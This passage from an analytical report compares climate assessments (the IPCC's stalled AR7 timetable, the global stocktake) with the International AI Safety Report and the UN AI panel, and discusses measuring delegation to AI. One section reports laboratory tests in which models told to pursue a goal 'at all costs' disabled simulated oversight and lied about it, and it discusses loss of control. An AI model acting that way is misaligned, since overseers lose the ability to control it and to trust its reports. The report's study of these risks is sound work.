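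### From the stocktake to the 2035 pledges

Governments had until 10 February 2025 to submit NDCs with targets for 2035. Only 13 of the 195 Parties met the deadline. They included the United States, where the outgoing Biden administration had filed a pledge shortly before President Trump ordered the country out of the agreement. By the end of September, 64 Parties had filed, and the total reached about 120 by the close of the Belém summit in November.

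UNEP's yearly *Emissions Gap Report* converts the pledges into an estimate of warming this century. The 2024 and 2025 editions came out on either side of most of the new NDCs:

| Assumption | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Governments carry out all their NDCs | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| Governments continue current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C |

The first row shows an apparent improvement of about 0.3°C. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of it to changes in method, and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves roughly 0.1°C for other governments' new promises. In October 2026 Inside Climate News reported that a further UN report had found the 1.5°C limit no longer feasible.

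Even this small change is hard to attribute to the stocktake. The treaty already required new NDCs in 2025, so most governments would have written one without a stocktake. Most of the 64 early filers explained how the stocktake had informed their pledges, but the rules require this explanation, and a ministry can write it after settling on a target.

The form of the pledges is slightly better evidence of the stocktake's influence. The Dubai decision encouraged governments to set targets that cover every sector and all greenhouse gases. In September 2025 China did this for the first time, pledging to cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. But China and the United States had already promised in November 2023, two weeks before the Dubai summit opened, that their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. The stocktake was therefore not the source of that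 promise, though it may have made it harder to abandon.

Renewable energy raises the same difficulty. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the world added about 300 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2022, 470 in 2023 and 580 in 2024. The largest jump came in 2023, before the Dubai target could have had any effect, and falling solar panel prices explain much of it. The target still gives campaigners and investors a number to hold governments to.

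The fossil fuel text has so far led to little further agreement. The Belém summit left fossil fuels out of its main decision, although more than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from them. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments could not agree on a main decision because they disputed similar wording. AllAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) reports that the talks ran 44 hours over time and that such a deadlock had happened only once before.

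Delegates in Antalya also disagreed about whether a UN programme on emission cuts should help to carry out the Dubai outcome. Chatterjee (2026), in *Divergences surface over the mitigation work programme*, reports that the European Union, small island states and the least developed countries argued that it should. India, Egypt, the Arab Group and others replied that the programme should not impose targets on them. Those governments resisted putting the Dubai text into practice by relying on the same "nationally determined" principle that had made the text possible.

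The stocktake's clearest achievement is an agreed statement of how far the pledges fall short. The Parties to the Paris Agreement adopted it by consensus, so none can easily disown it. There is no good evidence that the stocktake made the pledges much stronger.

### Two calendars that rarely meet

If every IPCC cycle took seven years, one would end in the same year as a five-yearly stocktake only once every 35 years. The timing worked well for the first stocktake. All three of the IPCC's main reports were out by April 2022, two months before the technical assessment began, and the synthesis report followed in March 2023.

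IPCC members had anticipated the problem and considered it in 2017, according to Bomzan (2026) in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. They could shorten the cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update halfway through, or keep it at seven and write special reports for the stocktakes. A task group examined these options and reached deadlock.

The Dubai decision then invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the second and later stocktakes. It could not instruct the IPCC, which is not a body under the climate treaties. The ozone treaty leaves less room for a dispute over timing, because its Article 6 fixes when the assessments take place. A government that wanted a later report would have to persuade the others to depart from the treaty.

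Governments set the schedule for each IPCC cycle by consensus. Øvrebø (2026) notes in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* that in earlier cycles they routinely followed the scientists' advice. According to Carbon Brief, governments took between 7 months and 1 year 11 months to agree on a schedule in the first six cycles. The seventh cycle, AR7, began in July 2023 and, almost three and a half years later, still has no timetable for its main reports.

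### Six sessions without agreement

| Session | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | January 2024 | Synthesis report set for 2029; no dates for the three main reports |
| Sofia | July–August 2024 | No dates |
| Hangzhou | February–March 2025 | Outlines agreed; no dates |
| Lima | October 2025 | Budget and activities for 2026 agreed; no dates |
| Bangkok | March 2026 | No dates |
| Addis Ababa | October 2026 | Four options, but no dates and no budget for 2027 |

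The sessions became steadily harder. The one in Hangzhou ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The bulletin's reporters are allowed to attend the closed meetings, so most public accounts depend on them. In Lima, the scientists who lead the reports offered a compromise that would have lengthened the review periods and moved the last approval session from July to September 2028. Grenada called this "a compromise of a compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025). The proposal failed too, and governments agreed only that work could continue through 2026.

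Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, left the timetable off the draft agenda for Bangkok because he saw no sign of flexibility. India, Saudi Arabia, China and several other countries objected, and delegates put it back. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records Saudi Arabia's warning that postponing the matter to the next session could leave the IPCC without an approved budget. The postponement did leave the IPCC without an approved budget in October.

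In Addis Ababa delegates came up with seven options and cut them to four. Bomzan gives the dates on which governments would approve each report:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change | Reports ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
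| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028, so nobody was trying to keep it out of the stocktake. The disagreement is over the other two reports, which cover the damage climate change does and what governments could do about it.

Under every option, those two reports would also miss the technical assessment, which ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed approving all three reports between February and April, but that was not among the final four options. Even the fastest options would therefore serve the second stocktake much less well than AR6 served the first. The collection of information has already begun, and Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate secretariat staff member, told Carbon Brief that the reports really ought to be there when it starts.

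The remaining dispute is over whether ministers will have the reports during the final negotiation. Goldberg expects that having them would put ministers under much more pressure to agree on something ambitious, but he doubts that it would change their basic interests.

### Whether 2028 is too soon

Supporters of the 2028 dates include the European Union's members, many other developed countries, and most small island states and least developed countries. They argue that a stocktake without the two reports would rely on findings from 2022. At the Lima session, Vanuatu said a delay would deprive countries of important information before major negotiations. Hare fears that governments would instead use weaker research that suits them.

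The other group includes India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Russia, China and South Africa. They argue that close deadlines favour countries with large ministries and well-funded universities. A small climate office might have to comment on two long drafts at once while preparing for a UN summit. Researchers in poorer countries also need more time to publish in journals before the IPCC's cut-off date. Patricia Nying'uro, who coordinates Kenya's dealings with the IPCC, has said that the schedule leaves developing countries too little time "to conduct research, publish their findings and have meaningful input".

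India also argues that the IPCC exists to assess climate science for everyone and should not arrange its work around one treaty's review. Skea replies that, under its own rules, the IPCC should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible.

Past cycles give some idea of whether the schedule is tight. The figures below are calculated from dates in Carbon Brief and Bomzan.

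| Cycle | Start of cycle to last main report | First to last main report |
|---|---|---|
| Third (1997–2001) | 3 years 6 months | 2 months |
| Fourth (2002–2007) | 5 years 1 month | 3 months |
| Fifth (2008–2014) | 6 years | 7 months |
| Sixth (2015–2022) | 6 years 6 months | 8 months |
| Seventh, option 1 | 5 years 2 months | 4 months |
| Seventh, option 3 | 6 years | 14 months |

Option 1 would be ten months shorter than the fifth cycle and sixteen months shorter than the sixth, with the approval sessions closer together than in either. The slower group is therefore right that it would give authors and governments less time than they have recently had. The fourth cycle took about as long, however, so Bomzan is wrong to call the schedule unprecedented in an account for the Third World Network that favours this group. The literature has grown enormously since the fourth cycle, so it is a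 less reassuring precedent. On the other hand, the pandemic slowed the sixth cycle, which also included three special reports, while the seventh has one.

Option 3 would give researchers about nine more months for the report on impacts and ten for the one on limiting climate change, if the cut-off dates moved with the approval dates. The extra time could matter for a paper already in review, but it would do little about the shortage of money and research posts that keeps many African scientists from publishing in journals. Representation among IPCC authors is less of a problem than it was, and people from developing countries make up 52% of the author team for the AR7 report on limiting climate change.

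The countries with the fewest officials are also divided. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists the Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries group among those pushing for 2028. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, noticed that delegations with even less capacity did not raise some of the problems the blocking governments complained of, such as reviews that fell in holiday periods. She thought that some of those governments' concerns about fairness were genuine, and that others hid motives they would not state in public.

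One likely motive is protecting fossil fuel production. The Austrian news agency APA, in News.at's *Weltklimarat IPCC kann seine Arbeit zunächst fortsetzen* (2026), points out that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China all produce large amounts of oil, gas or coal and resist demands for deeper cuts. The two reports they want to delay are the most likely to support such demands. But this motive cannot explain Kenya's position, since Kenya generates most of its electricity from renewable sources and has little fossil fuel to protect. De Pryck, who researches IPCC approval sessions, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, along with legitimate points about inclusion. That seems the fairest reading, and the obstruction would be harder to sustain if the complaint about inclusion had no substance.

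### How consensus favours delay

By most accounts, a majority of governments prefers 2028, but they have not secured it because the IPCC decides by consensus and a few determined members can prevent a decision. In Bangkok, India argued that, for the same reason, the number of countries speaking for or against a position does not matter.

Long sessions make the imbalance worse. Small delegations often have fixed flights and no spare staff, so they leave on time while larger ones stay. Sonia Seneviratne, a vice-chair of the physical science group, complained after the Hangzhou session that the small island states most in favour of an early timetable had left before the final decision.

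Governments even dispute the record of who blocked what. The IPCC's draft minutes describe the arguments without naming the countries that made them. Germany and France wanted names, while Saudi Arabia and India were content with the drafts. By March 2026, governments had failed to approve the minutes of three sessions in a row. Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC author, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that it may be time to declare "that most agree and who blocks". Leaving names out of the minutes spares individual governments from criticism, as the stocktake does, and here it makes delay easier for those who want it.

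For the first three years, the lack of a timetable did little practical harm. Governments approved one year's work at a time, and authors kept to a schedule that would allow approval in 2028. But Skea warned in April 2026 that the proposals start to differ in 2027, when they require author meetings and reviews on different dates. Staff cannot budget for a meeting without knowing whether it will take place. He said finishing all the reports in 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

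### The money, and the session of December 2026

The Addis Ababa talks broke down on 16 October. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes a "serious funding crisis", because governments had also failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the cycle. In November, scientists working on the reports warned about funding and the timetable in an open letter, as Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

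The IPCC does not pay its authors, but it needs money for meetings and for the travel of participants from developing countries. This money comes from a trust fund to which governments contribute voluntarily. The fund held 17.8 million Swiss francs at the start of 2025. By the end of June it had received 1.2 million and spent 2.9 million. The fund still had money, but it was shrinking as the expensive part of the cycle approached. The immediate crisis in October 2026 was that nobody had authorised spending for 2027.

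The United States had provided 30% of all direct contributions in the IPCC's history, but it had paid nothing for 2025 by the middle of that year. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. In practice the IPCC has lost its largest funder, and Table.Media reported in March that the withdrawal had put its budget under significant pressure. The withdrawal's legal effect is less clear, because any member of the UN or WMO may take part in the IPCC, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin still counted 195 member countries that month.

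Governments resumed the suspended session online on 1 December and finished early on 4 December. They agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until their next meeting in person, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea welcomed the constructive tone. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, as calling the IPCC's press release "misleading", because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Robert McSweeney of Carbon Brief wrote on 4 December that he had heard the decision allowed work to continue until the Singapore session, about three months away, but left other important milestones open.

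The Singapore meeting comes after Skea's deadline for a 2028 timetable. That deadline may have been too strict, since a chair who wants a decision has reason to set an early date, and authors have kept drafting. But each month without an agreed schedule makes options 1 and 4 harder to carry out and has little effect on option 3, so governments that want the later dates can get them through delay, without persuading the others.

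If the two reports miss COP33, negotiators will still have other evidence to use. In the first stocktake, governments also submitted UNEP's yearly reports, updates from the International Energy Agency and work by charities such as Oxfam. But the governments at the talks have not accepted these sources in advance, so a delegation that dislikes a number can dismiss its source. The Singapore session is also due to consider a special report on climate change and cities, the first report of the cycle. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia thinks it could provide a good scientific basis for discussing emission cuts if the main report on them comes too late.

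## The first international scientific panels on AI

Governments asked for the two international assessments of AI but do not approve the text, so they cannot hold it up as they have held up the IPCC's reports. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit, has appeared in two full editions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Both groups of experts work much faster than the IPCC, with far thinner evidence.

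### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The governments there wanted a shared scientific report on what advanced AI could do and what risks it posed. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, chaired the report.

The UK government (2024) published an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In October and November 2025, Bengio's team issued two shorter updates, one on new capabilities and their risks and the other on safeguards. The team explained that AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, since important developments could come within months or even weeks.

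Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that a team of more than 30 people wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, with full discretion over its content. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and an advisory panel. The panel's members, nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), gave technical feedback but could not veto anything. The 29 countries include China and India but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

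The second edition covers less than the first. It addresses only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio writes in the foreword that the narrower scope also avoids duplicating the UN panel's work.

The team used research published before December 2025, and some of its findings are already out of date. It reported that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

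### The UN panel and its preliminary report

The UN General Assembly decided in 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, but governments took almost another year to agree on the details. They adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, and they can add briefs on particular themes. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel may not consider military uses.

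UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. Minkara records that the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint them. The United States objected, and its representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. He or she also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Two American and two Chinese experts nevertheless sit on the panel.

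The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The panel first met in March 2026 and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. The members broadly agree with the report, but none has to endorse every point. Like the IPCC, the panel depends on voluntary contributions, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

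The two assessments overlap a good deal. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two more UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may choose the wrong measures if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof.

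Two separate air-sampling networks recorded the fall in CFC-11 emissions, so each result could be checked against the other. Agreement between the two AI reports is weaker confirmation because the reports share people and sources.

### Delegation, autonomy and loss of control

Neither report has a chapter on delegation to AI. The subject comes up in passages on loss of control, human autonomy and AI agents.

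Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Their eight-page section covers only "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines attempts to control it. This would require the system to have the ability to resist, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. This is close to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. The writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it knew the argument when it left out passive loss of control.

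The report's discussion of settings is relevant to both kinds. It distinguishes the importance of the systems an AI can affect, the resources it can reach, and the permissions it has. All three depend on people's decisions, whether or not the AI ever misbehaves.

The section on human autonomy covers part of what the footnote leaves out, but its evidence is about individuals. Bengio and colleagues report that doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. The study behind this figure, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 6% figure understates this fall, which was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. But the study was observational, so a change in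 workload or patient mix might explain some of the fall.

A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants gives firmer evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Another study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. That result is harder to interpret, because people who dislike checking things may use AI more.

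The UN panel describes an experiment with almost a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. A standard chatbot improved their results on mathematics practice by 48%, and a version that gave guided hints by 127%. Students who had relied on the standard chatbot did worse when tested later, a problem that the version with hints largely avoided. The way people delegate a task to AI can therefore matter as much as whether they delegate it.

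The main claims about delegation and control rest on very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors found fewer growths unaided after working with AI | Bengio and colleagues | Observational study |
| People leave AI errors uncorrected when correcting them takes effort | Bengio and colleagues | Randomised experiment |
| Students who relied on a standard chatbot learned less | UN panel | Randomised experiment |
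| AI models have disabled simulated oversight | Bengio and colleagues | Laboratory tests |
| The risk of losing control grows as agents gain more freedom to act | UN panel | Argument, with no source cited |
| Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are underdeveloped | UN panel | A theoretical paper from 2015 |
| Individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider social effects | Bengio and colleagues | Argument, which they call "highly speculative" |

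In the laboratory tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models then disabled the simulated oversight and made false statements about what they had done. The tests show that models can behave this way when given such an instruction, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

The UN panel makes stronger claims about control than its sources support. The 2015 paper it cites is a theoretical discussion rather than a test, and it predates today's AI agents by years, so it cannot show how well current methods work on them. The claim that nobody has a reliable method may well be right, and proof of such a claim is hard to cite.

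The panel is more convincing on human oversight. It points out that nobody has yet made oversight a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person can intervene, whether an action can be undone, and who is accountable. It also notes that putting a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve results. This may be because, as the experiment on automation bias suggests, reviewers who find it tiresome to disagree with the machine often let its mistakes through.

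Both groups acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a slow harm is under way. Bengio and colleagues write that small losses of autonomy could accumulate across the economy, politics and society until they cross some threshold, but that nobody has methods to detect or measure these combined effects. The UN panel writes that existing evidence captures "snapshots" but not "the cumulative trajectory".

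### What changes between editions

The IPCC has addressed whether people are warming the planet in six assessments over three decades, so readers can follow how its answer has developed. Neither AI assessment yet tracks delegation to AI in this way.

Each section on risks in the 2026 Safety Report lists developments since January 2025, some of them with figures. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024, though this includes workers who use AI without letting it make decisions. The updates on human autonomy mostly lack figures. They report that AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, have become more common, and that evidence of automation bias has accumulated. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, so they would struggle to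 measure it consistently over time.

The narrower scope also makes the editions harder to compare. For example, the 2026 edition does not reassess the risks to privacy, so readers cannot use it to tell whether those risks have grown since the 2025 edition. However, it includes forecasts and scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030, which later teams could check against events.

The UN panel has published only one report, so it has no earlier findings to compare it with. It could update its charts of AI test scores every year, but such tests quickly stop being useful. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the scores no longer distinguish between them. The panel has not defined a fixed set of indicators or a scale of confidence like the IPCC's calibrated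 language. If it writes next year that a risk has grown "significantly", readers will have no way to tell how large the increase is. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, which Eleonore Fournier-Tombs wrote before the panel had any members, called for a method the panel could repeat each year.

### Independence from governments

The three bodies give governments very different roles:

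| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between main reports | 5–8 years | About a year | A year |
| What governments do | Agree the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members and hear updates up to twice a year |
| Who has the last word on the summary | Governments, with the authors' consent | The writing team and chair | The 40 members |

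The UN panel also writes its own rules. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts this with the IPCC, whose member governments decide how it handles conflicts of interest, prepares reports and makes decisions. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the procedures to the panel's leaders.

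Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that a scientific panel's findings lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but may be irrelevant to policymakers if the panel is cut off from governments completely. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose channel for guiding the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any such channel.

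The preliminary report already shows one benefit of independence. In its summary, the UN panel states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability. Governments might well have cut these sentences if they had controlled the text, as they cut the graphs of emissions by income group from the IPCC's 2014 summary. They also cannot argue for years about when the panel should report, because the resolution requires an annual report.

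No government has agreed to the panel's findings, so any government can ignore its report without contradicting itself. Before the panel wrote its first report, governments also had no chance to tell it which questions they needed answered. The panel has said it will take on tasks they set, but until they set some, it has to guess what would be useful to a finance ministry in Nairobi or a regulator in Jakarta.

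The panel probably did not lose the support of the United States by keeping governments out. The United States objected to any international body having authority over AI, and a right to approve the text would mainly have given it a way to weaken the report. Its approval of the IPCC's 2018 summary did not commit it to the findings. Developing countries are a different case, because they asked for a closer connection to the panel and did not get one. Many of them have few experts of their own to interpret a report that they did not help to shape.

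The annual schedule can also reduce credibility. Oweke notes that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts. The UN panel says it will consult outside experts more widely after its preliminary report. That report contains some slips. Its summary says, without naming a country, that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The section on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60% of employment in the United States, in jobs that did not exist in 1940.

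The panel also strays from its mandate in places. Mila says that Bengio and Ressa left out policy recommendations to keep the work strictly evidence-based and avoid politicising it. Yet the panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, which is effectively a policy recommendation. A delegate would almost certainly have objected to that wording in an IPCC approval session.

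### Panel members from AI companies

Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. According to Oweke, however, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Companies also fund much AI research, which favours commercial questions over social ones. The Safety Report is more independent of companies. AI companies commented on a draft, but none of its listed writers works for a leading AI developer.

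An AI panel may benefit from including company staff. The ozone treaty's technology panel relied on industry engineers because they knew which substitutes worked. Companies likewise hold much of the information that outsiders want about advanced AI. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. But employees who know about unpublished tests may not be free to discuss them. If so, including them would add a conflict of interest without giving the panel that information.

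The UN General Assembly requires the panel's members to disclose their interests when they are nominated and throughout their terms. Unlike the ozone treaty's rules, its requirements don't specify when a member must stay out of a discussion, so the panel would have to write that rule itself. It needs one because its subjects include the market power of its members' employers.

The four company employees on the 40-member panel cannot outvote the rest, and the warnings about concentrated power were kept despite their presence. Companies may have more influence through the research that the panel has to work with. If they pay for most studies of AI, even a panel with no company employees would be summarising research that the industry had largely shaped.

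### Who is responsible for what AI does

Two weeks after the report came out, Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, criticised its language. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel describes AI systems as if they acted alone and leaves out the people who build and release them.

Salvaggio first objects to the UN panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", but the UN panel writes of machines that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio also objects to the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He says companies strengthened this habit by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and executives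 released the products anyway because their business depended on keeping users engaged. He recommends the IPCC as a model because it says plainly that human activity causes global warming.

Salvaggio is right that the definition and many of the examples leave out the people responsible, but wrong to suggest that they are almost entirely missing from the UN panel's report. Elsewhere in it, the panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and when to release a model. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and attributes it to choices about training, prompting and design. Salvaggio himself quotes a line in which the panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

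He also goes too far when he treats the behaviour of AI models as simply engineered. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do after training. A company can be responsible for releasing a model that deceives people without having intended the deception. A regulator would need to know both that the company decided to release the model and that it did not fully understand it.

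The IPCC is a less straightforward model than Salvaggio suggests. It attributes warming to humanity as a whole, but governments have resisted summaries that compare countries, so it is much harder for the panel to say which people are responsible.

His criticism is especially relevant to delegation, because an AI system normally gets a task when somebody decides to give it one. If a report says only that AI is taking over the screening of benefit claims, readers cannot tell whether a minister ordered the change, a supplier promoted it or overworked staff gradually came to rely on it. A government would need to know this to reverse the change.

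### The Geneva dialogue

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and others. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the panel released its report. A small delegation would have had little time to read the report and consult its ministries at home. In the last round of ozone assessments, by contrast, the Parties scheduled their discussion for the year after they received the reports.

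At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The panel later presented its findings in Geneva, where Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. IISD, a sustainable development institute that covers UN meetings, reports that participants stressed that cooperation on AI should be based on science.

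Under the resolution, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion that produces a written summary by two co-chairs. The UN General Assembly gave it no power to adopt limits or targets, so governments in Geneva could welcome the panel's findings without committing themselves to anything. By contrast, the Parties to the ozone treaty can adopt a binding adjustment in response to an assessment, and the global stocktake at least ends in a decision that governments negotiate.

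The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York, have the more demanding task of holding consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the panel. The review will take place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may use it to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue as they are. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the panel may have published only one comprehensive report by the time governments consider its future.

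## What can be measured about delegation to AI

There is no measure of delegation to AI comparable to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Much of the most detailed evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers a week of conversations, six months of research work and the speed at which the company's models improve. It is hard to tell from any of these whether humans are losing influence.

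### What makes a gas measurement useful

Four properties make measurements of carbon dioxide and CFCs useful to governments.

Climate scientists and ozone scientists each have an agreed quantity to measure. A part per million of carbon dioxide means the same thing in Hawaii and in Tasmania, whoever takes the sample. Several different gases destroy ozone, but equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) combines their effects into a single number.

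Climate scientists also have a long baseline. The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa starts in 1958 at about 315 parts per million, and the level is now above 420. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice extend the record back about 800,000 years, so they can tell whether the present level is unusual.

Carbon dioxide has *a known link to harm*. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. Governments can plan with that range, even though it is wide.

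Finally, the *observers are independent of those responsible*. Anyone can sample the air without a coal company's permission. Scientists found the new CFC-11 emissions using top-down estimates, which rely on atmospheric measurements that the factories could not have withheld.

A statistic can be useful without all four properties. Governments compile their own unemployment figures, for instance, and economists still rely on them, partly because the definitions are public and the figures can be checked against other surveys. But the more of these properties a measure lacks, the more a reader has to take on trust.

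### Use, reliance and loss of influence

People often use "delegation" to mean three different things. *Use* means that a person or institution gives a task to an AI system. *Reliance* means that they would do noticeably worse without it, or could not carry on at all. *Loss of influence* means that people can no longer change the outcome, whether by overruling the system, replacing it or changing the rules it works under. Kulveit and colleagues worry about loss of influence across a whole society.

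Usage figures cannot show whether an organisation merely uses an AI system, relies on it or has lost influence over it. In an imaginary tax office, an AI system drafts every letter, so the usage figure is always 100%. In the first year, officials read each draft and could easily write the letters themselves. Five years later, nobody on the staff has ever written one, and a breakdown would stop the work. The office now relies on the system, but the minister can still order a change of policy or hire another supplier. The minister loses influence only if those orders stop making a difference, perhaps because one supplier controls the system and the office has no way to leave.

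Real data show the same gap between use and influence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a person's instructions. In a typical session, the person decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, who were also the best able to judge the result.

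This is fairly good evidence that people can use AI heavily and still direct it firmly, at least in programming. It is weaker evidence about who is really in charge. A person who picks one of three plans Claude suggested has made the planning decision, but Claude has narrowed the choice.

Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three independent groups, including one at Stanford and one at Oxford, studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. This finding describes how people use AI. To establish reliance, researchers would also need to know whether those people could have done the tasks alone, and to establish a loss of influence, whether they could still reject what Claude produced.

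Usage figures can also understate how much has been delegated. One system that ranks applicants for public housing might account for a tiny share of a country's AI use, yet leave thousands of applicants, and the officials who used to decide, with no say in the result.

### Signs of disempowerment in chatbot conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to loss of influence, though only in individuals. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

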